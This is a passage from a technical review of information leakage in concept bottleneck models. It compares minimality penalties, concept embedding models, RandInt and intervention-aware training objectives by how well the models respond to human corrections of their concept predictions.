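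Their remedy starts from their strict definition of leakage, under which a unit should hold nothing about the input beyond its own concept. They call this condition minimality. Write *X* for the input, *Cⱼ* for the true value of concept *j*, and *Zⱼ* for the value of its unit. The unit is minimal if

I(*Zⱼ*; *X* | *Cⱼ*) = 0.

For example, the fur unit must behave the same way for all animals with fur, whether they are cats or dogs, in daylight or at night. The condition covers leakage about both the label and other concepts, because the encoder can get either kind of information only from the input.

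To enforce it, Almudévar and colleagues give each state of a concept a target distribution *q*(*zⱼ* | *cⱼ*) and add a penalty for departing from it. The penalty is the KL divergence from the target to the distribution of unit values that the encoder produces for the input, *p*(*zⱼ* | *x*). Averaged over the data, it splits into two parts:

average penalty = I(*Zⱼ*; *X* | *Cⱼ*) + average KL(*p*(*zⱼ* | *cⱼ*) ‖ *q*(*zⱼ* | *cⱼ*)).

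Neither part can be negative, so the penalty is always at least as large as the unwanted information, and pushing it to zero removes that information. If both distributions are bell curves of fixed width, the only part that training can change is a squared distance,

(*gⱼ*(*x*) − *m*)² / (2*s*²),

where *gⱼ*(*x*) is the encoder's output for the concept, *s* is the width of the target curve, and *m* is a fixed prototype: +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent.

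The squared distance penalizes the kind of gap that the ordinary concept loss allows. With *s* = 1, outputs of 4 for cats and 5 for dogs now incur penalties of 0.5 and 2. The penalty for a gap of 1 is smallest when the outputs are 2.5 and 3.5, at 0.125 each. By the formula above, the unit can then carry at most 0.125 nats about which animal it is, or 0.18 bits of the one bit needed.

Without random noise in the unit's value, an encoder can shrink the gap almost to nothing and lose no information, because the head can magnify it with larger weights. If training adds noise of a fixed size, the head magnifies the noise along with the gap, so a smaller gap carries less information.

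### What a correction means in a minimal model

Training an ordinary concept model doesn't define which number a correction should use for "fur is present". The unit for this concept takes a range of values across animals with fur, and any single value from that range may suit some inputs and not others.

In a minimal model, the training penalty determines which value to use for a correction. Training pushes a concept's unit towards +3 for every input that has the concept, so when a person marks the concept as present, the model sets the unit to +3. The head often received this value during training, with the same meaning. For both cats and dogs, the fur and tail units would be near +3, so confirming them would barely change the prediction. The model could not have told cats from dogs before the correction either.

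If minimality holds exactly, however, a person has almost nothing to correct. An encoder that misses the fur on hairless-looking breeds gives different fur values to inputs that all have fur, so the fur unit carries information about the input beyond the true concept. Minimality therefore holds only if the encoder makes no systematic mistakes, but real encoders do make them, and corrections are meant to fix them. A head trained on the encoder's outputs can learn from the pattern of mistakes, for example that a missed "fur" suggests a particular breed, and correcting the mistake removes that clue. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 doesn't solve this problem, since a wrong 0 can be as informative as an unusual decimal.

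Even with the penalty, the unit's output still varies with the encoder's uncertainty. If the picture leaves a probability *p* that the concept is present, the squared penalty is smallest when the output is 3(2*p* − 1), which is 2.4 for *p* = 0.9 and 0 for *p* = 0.5. In Lockhart and colleagues' dataset, where a concept cannot be determined for any point with one particular label, a head could treat values near 0 as a sign of that label, and a truthful correction would still mislead it. The penalty therefore protects corrections best when the input shows the concept clearly.

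### Evidence from corrections

Almudévar and colleagues also tested corrections, but they present the results as curves without error figures, so the size of any gain is hard to compare with other work. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report numerical results for a related method in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. They penalise the total information that the concept layer holds about the input, while still training the layer to predict the concepts and the label. This penalty is less selective than minimality because it also counts information about the named concept.

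Galliamov and colleagues corrected random groups of concepts and averaged the accuracy over the whole intervention curve. For a jointly trained model with soft concepts on CUB, the average was 54.4% without the penalty and 65.6% or 64.6% with it, depending on the version. On AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs, the average rose from 84.8% to 91.5% or 92.2%. The accuracy of the unpenalised models dipped partway through the corrections, which Galliamov and colleagues attribute to leakage. The penalty also cut one leakage score on CUB, which measures impurity within individual concepts, from 4.69 to about 2.0.

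Two details weaken the case that removing leaked information produced the gain. Before any correction, the soft joint models on CUB had accuracies of 70.8% without the penalty and about 72.7% with it. Both are higher than the averages under correction, which is hard to reconcile with the steady rise that the paper describes for the penalised models. Galliamov and colleagues also estimated how much information the concepts contained about the input, and found less in their plain concept bottleneck models than in the penalised ones. The penalty seems to have changed what information the units contained, rather than simply reducing it.

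Park's test offers a cleaner contrast. Setting every concept to its true state lowered the label-free model's accuracy but raised the accuracy of three other models, which had shown little or no leakage when trained on shuffled concept labels. One of the three used hard concepts, and the other two modeled how concepts depend on one another. The leakiest of them reached 5% accuracy with shuffled labels, on a task where chance is 1%. But leakage was not the only difference, because the label-free model's head had never been trained on the values that the test put in.

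### The cost in accuracy

A unit that holds only its own concept cannot make up for a concept missing from the list. In the x-ray experiment, predicting from the tenth concept alone gave an error of 0.80 with the concept's true values and 0.79 in the independent model, but 0.44 in the joint model. Raising λ also lowers accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues found that their model with two of three concepts exceeded 90% accuracy for every λ up to 0.1, but fell well behind an ordinary network when λ was large. Almudévar and colleagues report lower task accuracy in their minimal models.

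Those who hold this view answer that the lost accuracy never came from the concepts. If a model appears to diagnose arthritis from one sign but also uses the rest of the x-ray, its apparent reasoning is misleading, and the lower score reflects how well that sign alone can support a diagnosis. The full x-ray results support this argument. Independent training raised the error only from 0.42 to 0.44 with all ten concepts, but by an average of 0.21 with a single concept. Most of that larger increase came from using so few concepts rather than from keeping the label out of them.

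Mahinpei and colleagues therefore propose using a better list of concepts. They take a large gap between soft and hard accuracy as a sign that the concepts are either irrelevant to the task, in which case the designer should look for others, or too coarse, in which case an expert should refine them. In their toy example, an expert splits weak concepts into sub-concepts that predict the label well.

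Galliamov and colleagues' results suggest that a penalty is a poor substitute for this work. After they removed a random half of the CUB concepts, the soft joint model's leakage score was 12.97 without the penalty and about 11 with it. Even the lower score was more than twice that of the unpenalised model with the full concept list.

Almudévar and colleagues also raise the possibility of adding a unit for information the concepts leave out. The spare unit in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment failed partly because the named units could still encode the missing concept, which minimality would prevent. But minimality applies only to the named units. Unless the designer also restricts the extra unit, it can duplicate a named concept, the risk Koh and colleagues saw in a residual path.

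When nobody can complete the list of concepts, removing leakage can reduce accuracy by more than corrections can restore. In Mahinpei and colleagues' task, the leaky model with two of the three concepts was more accurate before any correction than a leakage-free model could be after all of them. This result strengthens the opposing position. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model can keep its leaked information and still accept corrections.

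## The view that leaky models can be trained to accept corrections

A model that has to recognise reptiles when "scales" is not in its concept list cannot get the missing information from faithful estimates of its other concepts. Most real concept lists have gaps like this, so Espinosa Zarlenga argues that an accurate model needs leakage to supply the information about the label that the true concepts lack, I(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

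Generating the concept list automatically does not seem to close the gap. Label-free models still perform worse than ordinary networks in their developers' own evaluations, and Espinosa Zarlenga infers that their concept lists are incomplete too.

The argument also rests on the value judgement that interpretability does not justify a large loss of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in support, but a hospital that needs every correction to have a predictable effect might accept the loss. The claim is also limited by the concession that some leakage does harm. The goal is a model in which a correction changes the concept and leaves the leaked information intact.

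### Concept embedding models

One design with this property is older than the argument. In a concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Concept Embedding Models*, the encoder computes two vectors for each concept from the input. One vector, *c*⁺, represents the concept as present, and the other, *c*⁻, represents it as absent. In the image experiments each vector had 16 numbers. A small scoring layer turns the pair into a probability *p* that the concept is present, and the head receives the mixture

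ĉ = *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻.

A correction replaces *p* with 1 or 0. If the encoder gives a probability of 0.1 to a concept that is present, the head receives 0.1 *c*⁺ + 0.9 *c*⁻ before the correction and *c*⁺ alone after it.

Because both vectors depend on the input, leaked information can survive the swap. Suppose the vectors for "fur" are *c*⁺ = (1, 0.5) and *c*⁻ = (0, 0.5) for every cat, and (1, −0.5) and (0, −0.5) for every dog. The first entry indicates whether the animal has fur, and the second leaks which animal it is. If the encoder misses the fur on a dog and outputs *p* = 0.1, the head receives (0.1, −0.5). The correction changes this to (1, −0.5), so the head can still identify the dog. In an ordinary soft model, the head would receive the same corrected value, 1, for both animals.

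These vectors can hold a great deal of information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a concept embedding model on 28 of the 112 CUB concepts, then fitted a linear classifier to its vectors for each of the 84 withheld concepts. The classifiers' average accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model with the same total number of units, which has ordinary soft concepts plus a residual path. Both figures somewhat overstate how much the classifiers recovered, because many CUB concepts occur in only a few species and guessing "absent" is usually correct.

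Keeping the leaked information is not enough to make corrections work. In the same experiments, the hybrid model was accurate without corrections, and correcting its concepts left its residual units unchanged. But the corrections had little effect on its accuracy, and after several of them it was less accurate than even ordinary soft models. Its head could get most of the information for its predictions from the residual units.

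Concept embedding models responded much better, partly because of a training procedure called RandInt. For each training example, RandInt replaces each concept's predicted probability with its true value, independently and with probability 0.25. The head therefore receives pure *c*⁺ and *c*⁻ vectors during training. When RandInt sets a concept to its true value, the label prediction error adjusts only the vector that matches the truth, which makes that vector more useful to the head after a correction.

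RandInt was less effective for other designs. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied it to ordinary soft models, it helped slightly on CUB with the full concept list but made corrections less effective on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Eight attributes defined the CelebA label, but the models had concept labels for only six. A correction in a soft model erases whatever the unit leaked, so RandInt acts like dropout, which switches units off at random during training, and the head learns to rely less on each concept. Hybrid models trained with RandInt still did much worse under correction than concept embedding models.

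A later version simulates whole sequences of corrections. In *Learning to Receive Help*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023) objected that RandInt penalises a wrong label equally after one correction or ten, so a model has no special reason to improve as it gets more help. Their training procedure learns which concept to correct next, makes *T* simulated corrections, and weights the final error 1.1^*T* times as heavily as the initial one. The resulting models gained more from corrections than earlier concept embedding models, but also leaked more. The researchers suggested that leakage "may be a healthy byproduct" of richer concept representations, but said its consequences needed further study.

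### Sufficiency and localisation

Espinosa Zarlenga bases a definition of benign leakage on the idea behind these designs. The definition divides the encoder's output for concept *i* into the slot, *Aᵢ*, which a correction changes, and the extra part, *Eᵢ*, which is the rest. In a hybrid model, the slot is the concept's own unit and the extra part is the residual path, which all concepts share. Leakage is benign if two conditions hold.

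The first is sufficiency. Write *E* for all the extra parts together. They must contain everything that the input reveals about the label beyond the true concepts:

I(*Y*; *E* | *C*) ≈ I(*Y*; *X* | *C*).

The second is localisation. The information that a concept adds about the label must be in that concept's slot:

I(*Y*; *Aᵢ* | *Eᵢ*, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(*Y*; *Cᵢ* | *C*₋ᵢ).

The subscript −*i* means "all concepts except *i*". The right side is what the true value of concept *i* adds for someone who already knows the other true concepts. The left side is what the slot adds for a head that already has everything else the encoder produced.

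The earlier cat and dog model fails the first condition. It stores the one bit that the true concepts lack in its fur and tail slots, and it has no extra part, so *E* contains none of that information. Adding a unit *z* that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs would make the model sufficient. The model would also satisfy localisation, because once *z* is known, neither the true value of "fur" nor the fur slot adds any information about the label.

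Localisation fails when the extra part duplicates a concept. Suppose the list also contains "retractable claws", whose true value identifies the animal. If *z* already identifies the animal, the claws slot adds nothing, and the head can assign it zero weight. A large residual path has ample capacity for such copies.

Neither condition constrains the head. In the model with fur, tail and *z*, the head might compute P(cat) = σ(20 × (fur − tail)) and give *z* no weight. Both conditions would hold exactly, but correcting fur and tail would still reduce the prediction to chance. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this, describing benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections, but not as a guarantee. The claim of necessity applies only to models that have incomplete concept sets and need both properties, since an independent model can respond to corrections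 without leakage if its users accept lower accuracy. Verghese and colleagues have since proved that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

### Training on fully corrected concepts

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint training objective:

task loss + λ × concept loss + λ_int × L_int.

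L_int is the task loss after setting every concept to its true value and leaving the extra parts as the encoder produced them. Computing it takes only one more pass through the head. For a concept embedding model, this increased training time by about 10%.

In the model with fur, tail and *z*, the fully corrected input is (1, 1, *z*). A head that uses only the difference between fur and tail gives every animal a probability of 0.5, so L_int is 0.693. Training can reduce it only by putting weight on *z*. If the head adds 2*z* to its score, L_int falls to 0.127. Single corrections also become safer, since setting fur to 1 for a dog now gives P(cat) = 0.27 instead of 0.73, and the label stays correct. Without *z*, no head could bring L_int below 0.693.

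Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising L_int maximises sufficiency. The proof has four steps:

1. After a full correction, the head receives the true concepts *C* and the extra parts *E*. Its average log loss is H(*Y* | *C*, *E*) plus the head's own error, which is never negative.
2. If the head is flexible enough to output the true probability of each label, the best head has no error of its own, and the lowest possible loss is H(*Y* | *C*, *E*).
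3. This equals H(*Y* | *C*) − I(*Y*; *E* | *C*). The data fix the first term, so the encoder can reduce the loss only by increasing the second.
4. The encoder computes *E* from the input, so I(*Y*; *E* | *C*) cannot exceed I(*Y*; *X* | *C*). Sufficiency holds when it reaches that limit.

The proof assumes that a correction puts the true concept in its slot and leaves *E* unchanged. In an ordinary soft or logit model, *E* is empty, so L_int can train the head to use true concept values but cannot preserve leaked information. Espinosa Zarlenga describes independent training as the limit of L_int as λ_int grows without bound.

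Real training also departs from the other assumptions. The heads in these experiments are linear, so their own error may not reach zero, and the training data are finite, so the residual units can memorise examples. Memorisation was a particular concern with SUN Attributes, which has 717 types of scene and only about 20 images of each, so Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the residual units when training on it.

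Espinosa Zarlenga also treats RandInt as an implicit form of L_int. But L_int trains the head only on full corrections, while RandInt trains it almost entirely on partial ones. With 22 concepts and a 0.25 chance of correcting each, RandInt would set all of them to their true values about once in 17 trillion examples.

### Why a concept might stay in its slot

L_int does not enforce localisation. In the claws example, L_int can reach its minimum even if the head never uses the claws slot, because a unit *z* identifies the animal. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises why localisation may arise anyway. When several solutions fit the data, gradient descent tends to find a simple one (simplicity bias). L_int puts the true value of each concept in its slot. If the head uses that value, the encoder has to store only the information that the concepts lack. If the head relies on the extra units instead,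 the encoder must also work out the concept from the input and store a second copy of it in those units. The first solution seems simpler, so training should favour it.

Some indirect evidence supports this view. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) built a concept embedding model whose vectors combine a fixed part, the same for every image, with an image-specific part. They added a loss similar to L_int. It simulates corrections by measuring the error in the label when the head receives only the fixed parts that match the true concepts. With this loss in place, the model still responded strongly to corrections when they set the weight of the concept loss to zero, so the link between each concept and its slot came from the simulated corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga reports a similar result for an ordinary network trained with L_int and no concept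 loss.

These results show that the head learned to use the slots, but not that the extra parts were free of copies, which localisation requires. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks the information terms in the definition are probably intractable to estimate for large representations, and did not compare the complexity of the two solutions.

The rest of the training objective may also work against localisation. The ordinary task loss applies to uncorrected inputs, where the slots contain the encoder's estimates, some of which are wrong. A second copy of the concept or the label in the extra units can reduce that loss. If so, localisation should depend on the weight of L_int in training. For the main experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga selected L_int weights 5 or 10 times that of the task loss.

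### Corrections with 22 of the 112 CUB concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga tested these ideas on an incomplete version of CUB. It keeps all 200 species but only 7 of the 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which leaves 22 concepts. Every model had a linear head, and an oracle corrected all the concepts in a group together. Espinosa Zarlenga tried values of 0, 1, 5 and 10 for the weight λ_int and chose the one with the largest area under the intervention curve on validation data.

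Without L_int, some leaky models responded to corrections about as well as the independent model or better, and others did not respond at all.

| Model | Where leaked information can sit | Accuracy as corrections increase, without L_int | With L_int |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model with RandInt | Concept vectors | Rises | Not needed |
| Hybrid model, small residual path | Concept and residual units | Rises | Not needed |
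| Hybrid model, 500 residual units | Concept and residual units | Flat or falling | Rises |
| Concept embedding model without RandInt | Concept vectors | Flat or falling | Rises |
| Joint model with logit concepts | Concept units | Flat or falling | Rises |

The two concept embedding models differ only in their use of RandInt, so the training procedure, not the capacity for leakage, explains why only one responded to corrections. The incomplete concept set also mattered. With all 112 concepts, every model in the table gained from corrections even without L_int, though the concept embedding model without RandInt gained very little.

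The most striking case is the hybrid model with 500 residual units, whose residual path is more than twenty times as large as its concept layer. Trained with L_int, it reached 73.31% task accuracy before any correction, against 47.61% for the independent model. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the independent model's, with a mean AUC of 93.65% against 93.90%. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the independent model with every concept corrected, so its head was still using information that the 22 concepts lack. The two models' heads also gave the most weight to nearly the same concepts.

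The joint logit model improved for a different reason. It has no extra part, so L_int can help only by training the head to use the corrected values. Partial corrections can still remove leaked information that the head needs. This seems to have happened on an incomplete version of AwA2 that keeps 9 of the 85 concepts, where joint models with soft concepts and L_int were at first more accurate than the independent model but became less accurate when corrections began. Models whose leaked information survives a correction, such as hybrids and concept embedding models, responded well to corrections on this dataset and three others.

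### Letting a correction change the residual path

When a correction changes only the concept, the residual units may still reflect the same mistake. For example, an encoder that mispredicts a bird's beak may also store related errors in those units. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) therefore let corrections change the residual units too.

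For each image, their encoder outputs a joint Gaussian distribution over the concept logits and, by default, 20 residual logits. The distribution has a mean for each logit and a covariance for each pair, which describes how the two vary together. A correction fixes a concept's logit, and the model updates the others by the standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian. With one concept and one residual unit, the new mean of the residual logit is

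*μᵣ* + (cov / var) × (*ℓ* − *μ*),

where *μᵣ* is its old mean, *ℓ* is the corrected concept logit, *μ* and var are the mean and variance of the concept logit, and cov is the covariance between the two. If *μ* is −1, the variance is 1 and the covariance is 0.6, correcting the concept logit to 2 raises the residual logit's mean by 1.8. The model then converts the logits to probabilities, samples a 0 or 1 for each uncorrected unit, and passes the results to a linear head. Training includes L_int, with the residual units updated to match the true concepts.

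Marcou and colleagues compared this model with others on incomplete versions of CUB and AwA2. The stochastic model in the table uses the same kind of joint distribution for its concepts but has no residual units.

| Task accuracy before any correction | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Model with hard concepts | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic model | 49.0% | 68.4% |
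| Concept embedding model with RandInt | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model without L_int | 64.4% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic model with L_int | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| *Linear head given the true concepts* | *84.9%* | *76.2%* |

Leaked information can supply what the concepts lack or make up for the encoder's mistakes, and the last row helps separate these two uses. On AwA2, even perfect concept predictions would give a linear head only 76.2% accuracy, while the leaky models reached about 92%. They must be using information that the nine concepts lack, as the argument from incomplete lists predicts. On CUB, the 22 true concepts are enough for 84.9%, but the model with hard concepts reached only 47.9%, so most of its errors come from wrong concept predictions rather than missing concepts. Leakage on CUB therefore seems mainly to make up for the encoder's mistakes. This probably also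 explains much of the 26-point gap between the hybrid and independent models in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment, which used a concept set built in the same way.

Corrections still helped the residual stochastic model when concepts were missing. With all 22 CUB concepts corrected, its accuracy exceeded 90%, at least five points above the linear head with the same true concepts. That margin comes from information that remained in the residual units after the corrections. The model was also more accurate than the concept embedding model when an oracle corrected only a few concepts. But on the full AwA2 list, where the true concepts determine the label, the model fell short of the 100% that a linear head achieved from the true values, even with every concept corrected.

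Marcou and colleagues then increased the residual path from 20 units to 500 on incomplete CUB. Without L_int, corrections still improved the smaller model's accuracy, but the larger model's accuracy hardly changed however many concepts the oracle corrected. With L_int, both models improved strongly with corrections, and their accuracy curves were similar. Concept accuracy was similar in all four versions, so the difference came from how the head used the concepts.

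It is less clear how much the joint distribution contributes, because all four versions had it. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid models also responded to corrections after training with L_int, even though their residual units stayed fixed. Marcou and colleagues add that a concept and a residual unit can rise and fall together across images but have little covariance within any one image, so correcting the concept would barely change the residual unit.

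## Measured gains from corrections in leaky and leakage-controlled models

If leakage makes corrections fail, models with less leakage should gain more from corrections. Most experiments since 2020 are consistent with this prediction. But the models they compare usually differ in other ways too, above all in whether the head learned from predicted or true concept values.

A model with low accuracy before correction has more room to improve, so a large gain does not necessarily mean high final accuracy. Once a person has corrected every concept in a model without a residual path, the head receives only true concept values, so the encoder no longer affects the predicted label. Leakage can then lower accuracy only through what the head learned during training.

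### The first results on x-rays and birds

Corrections worked well in the first experiments on the OAI knee x-rays. Koh and colleagues found that supplying the true grades of two of the ten concepts cut the error in the predicted arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Most of these true grades came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus reading, so one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though confirming this would take studies with real users.

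The independent model was slightly worse than the others before any correction, but it had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected. Koh and colleagues explain both results by a distribution shift, meaning that the head receives different values in use than in training. The independent head is trained on true grades, so the shift occurs when it receives the encoder's predictions and disappears when they are all corrected. The sequential and joint heads are trained on the encoder's predictions, so for them corrections introduce the shift.

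This comparison reveals little about leakage because the two models' predicted concepts should leak about equally. The independent and sequential models train their encoders the same way, on concept labels alone, and the encoders had almost the same average concept error (0.529 and 0.527). The models differ in that only the sequential model's head could learn from the leaked information.

A control experiment came closer to varying leakage. The researchers lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 in the joint x-ray model, which gave the concepts much less weight in training. Replacing this model's concept predictions with the true grades slightly increased its error. However, a low λ both increases leakage and lets the concept predictions drift away from the true grades, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

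Replacing the x-ray models' three-layer head with a single linear layer made corrections less helpful, although accuracy before correction was similar. This happened even in the independent model, whose head was trained on true concept values. Koh and colleagues could not explain the result. One possible explanation is that the arthritis grade depends on combinations of signs, which a linear head cannot represent even when it receives the true values.

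On CUB, the independent model again gained the most from corrections, and the joint model did not improve. The researchers suspected that their percentile rule for correcting logits was the cause, and corrections did work better in their joint model that used soft concepts and the same λ. However, that model may also have leaked less, since Parisini and colleagues found less leakage in soft concepts than in logits.

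### Hard and soft models on complete concept sets

Havasi and colleagues compared hard and soft models on CUB and on the early warning score from hospital records. They trained soft models in all three ways and trained the heads of the hard models on true concepts. To classify an input, a hard model draws 200 lists of 0s and 1s according to the predicted concept probabilities, runs the head on each list and averages the answers. One of the hard models is also autoregressive, meaning it predicts the concepts one after another, taking the earlier ones into account.

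| Model | Hospital records: all concepts right | Hospital records: label right | CUB: all concepts right | CUB: label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 38.7% | 47.6% | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
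| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Concept accuracy here is the share of inputs for which the model predicts every concept correctly. An encoder that predicts each of the 112 CUB concepts with 97% accuracy would score only about 3% if its errors were independent.

The sequential and joint models quickly got worse as an oracle corrected more concepts, and they still made mistakes even after it had corrected all of them. The soft independent model and both hard models improved, and the hard autoregressive model did best on both datasets.

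Both concept sets were complete, so the harm from correcting every concept must come from the head misinterpreting the corrected values, not from missing information. A later result on CUB supports this. In *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a linear head on the true values of the 112 concepts, and it classified every bird correctly. The sequential and joint models also had linear heads, so they could have done the same with the corrected values if their heads had been trained on true values.

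The CUB comparison between hard and soft models has two other weaknesses. The hard models had a two-layer head, while the soft ones had a linear head. The hard models also trained for longer, with 150 passes through the data for the hard model and 200 for the autoregressive one, compared with 60 for the soft models. The extra training probably explains why the hard model predicted all concepts correctly for 68.0% of photographs and the soft independent model for 48.1%, since both encoders learn from concept labels alone. On the hospital records, where both trained for 20 passes, their concept accuracy was identical.

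The hospital experiment is the better test, because every model in it had a two-layer head and the same number of training passes. Four of the models also had the same concept accuracy, 38.7%. Of these four, corrections improved the two whose heads were trained on true concepts (the soft independent and hard models) and made the other two worse (the sequential model and the joint model with λ = 1).

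In this experiment, corrections did not require leak-free concept values. The soft independent model's encoder is trained in the same way as the sequential model's and passes on unrounded probabilities, so it should leak just as much. Corrections still worked because the model's head had never learned to use the leaked information.

Correcting one concept in the autoregressive model also updates the others, which is an advantage unrelated to leakage. Suppose the model gives "black wings" a probability of 0.5, and gives "red wings" a probability of 0.1 if the wings are black and 0.9 if they are not. When a person confirms that the wings are red, the model weights each of its sampled lists by the probability of red wings given that list's value for "black wings". This lowers the probability of black wings from 0.5 to 0.1. One correction therefore gives this model's head more information than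 an ordinary model's head would get, so the autoregressive model's accuracy can rise faster even if both models leak equally.

Havasi and colleagues also tested hard autoregressive models with incomplete concept sets. They added a residual path of 20 binary units for the hospital records and 100 for CUB, to capture what the missing concepts would have contributed. On the hospital records, corrections worked exactly as well as in a model trained on the complete set. On CUB, they were less effective with only one or two concept groups but soon caught up. During training, the head received the true concepts together with the residual units, as also happens when a model trains with Espinosa Zarlenga's L_int. This may be why corrections still worked despite the residual path, which Koh and colleagues had feared would make them useless.

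### Pairs of models with the same accuracy

A leaky model can look as good as a cleaner one until someone corrects it. Parisini and colleagues showed this with pairs of models that had nearly equal concept and task accuracy. They used three synthetic datasets with complete concept sets. TabularToy is a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' three-coordinate task, but with concept labels for the signs of all three coordinates. The other two, dSprites and 3dshapes, contain computer-generated images of simple shapes, with five and six concepts respectively.

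The researchers measured failure by training a new head on the true concepts and subtracting the model's accuracy after a full correction from the new head's accuracy. This shortfall from what was achievable can differ from the drop in the model's own accuracy. The new head reached 100% on all three datasets, so the accuracy after correction in the table is 100% minus the shortfall.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy before correction | Task accuracy after full correction | Shortfall |
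|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 100% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 69.9% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 100% | 0 points |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 86.1% | 13.9 points |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 32.6% | 67.4 points |

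The 3dshapes pair is the most striking. Both models predicted essentially every concept correctly, so the corrections almost always just rounded the predicted values to exact 0s and 1s. This did no damage in one model but made about two thirds of the labels wrong in the other. The same thing happened in the earlier cat and dog example, where confirming that an animal had fur could make a correct prediction wrong.

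These pairs show that accuracy alone is not enough to predict whether corrections will work. The researchers chose each pair because its models responded differently to corrections, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how often a leakier model responds worse. The TabularToy pair also compares two concept formats, and correcting a logit model requires a value, set by convention, to represent "present" or "absent". Some of the 30-point shortfall may come from that convention. The models in each of the other two pairs differ only in λ, but λ affects both how much the concepts leak and what the head learns from them.

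A broader experiment avoided selecting pairs by their outcome. For each of six dataset versions, the researchers trained 60 or 70 soft and logit models with values of λ from 0.01 to 10, or from 0.001 to 1 for 3dshapes. They then compared the shortfall with a concepts-task leakage score. For each concept, this score is the information that the predicted value carries about the label minus the information that the true value carries, divided by the entropy of the label. Negative results count as zero, and the score for a model is the average over its concepts:

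average of max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; *Y*) − I(*Cᵢ*; *Y*)] / H(*Y*)).

A score of 0.1 means that each unit carries, on average, extra information about the label equal to 10% of the label's uncertainty. The score is computed for one concept at a time, so it can be positive even when the concept set is complete, because the unit for one concept can carry information about the label that should come from another concept.

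The score correlated with the shortfall in every dataset version:

| Dataset | Correlation when the true concepts were less related | Correlation when they were more related |
|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| dSprites | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 3dshapes | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The weakest correlation, 0.54, is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). Squaring the correlations suggests that the score accounts for roughly 30% to 70% of the variation in shortfall between models. This is strong evidence that leakage and failed corrections occur together in jointly trained soft and logit models, but weaker evidence that one causes the other, because λ and the concept format varied across the models and could affect both.

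The relationship also did not hold for concept embedding models. Parisini and colleagues found severe leakage in these models, yet some had no shortfall after a full correction. This fits Espinosa Zarlenga's point that swapping one concept vector for another does not destroy the leaked information.

### Penalising information in the concepts

Comparing a model with and without a leakage penalty should isolate the effect of leakage better than comparing different designs, because the rest of the training can stay the same. Galliamov and colleagues made this comparison for six families of concept models. The penalty raised the soft joint model's average accuracy under correction on CUB, but, as noted earlier, those averages are hard to reconcile with the models' starting accuracies.

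A second measure, the total rise in accuracy divided by the number of corrected groups, is meant to measure the gain separately from the starting accuracy. It was 0.0013 for the unpenalised model, and 0.0691 and 0.0035 for the two penalised versions. The two penalised values differ by a factor of 20, although both versions had similar average accuracy. The larger value is also implausible. Over CUB's 28 concept groups it adds up to 1.9, which is impossible if accuracy is a fraction. If accuracy is in percentage points, the total rise is less than two points, which does not match the steady climb that the paper describes. The result therefore supports a higher average accuracy under correction, but gives no reliable figure for how much each model gained.

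The benefit also depended on the quality of the concepts. In another test on CUB, the researchers replaced some concepts with random ones before training.

| Concepts replaced | Average accuracy under correction, no penalty | With the first penalty | With the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.4% | 65.6% | 64.6% |
| 32 | 46.1% | 52.9% | 51.2% |
| 64 | 32.1% | 30.5% | 29.3% |

With 64 of the 112 concepts replaced by random ones, the unpenalised model did slightly better. This fits the idea that restricting a model to its concepts helps corrections only when the concepts contain enough information about the label. But random concepts also make corrections less useful, so the test does not isolate the effect of leakage.

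In these experiments, hard models started with much lower accuracy than the penalised soft models and gained little from the first few corrections, especially on the AwA2 animal photographs, although they reached high accuracy after many. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that a head receiving only 0s and 1s cannot make small adjustments for the errors that remain. A person who has time to correct only a few concepts might therefore be better off with a soft model, even if it leaks more.

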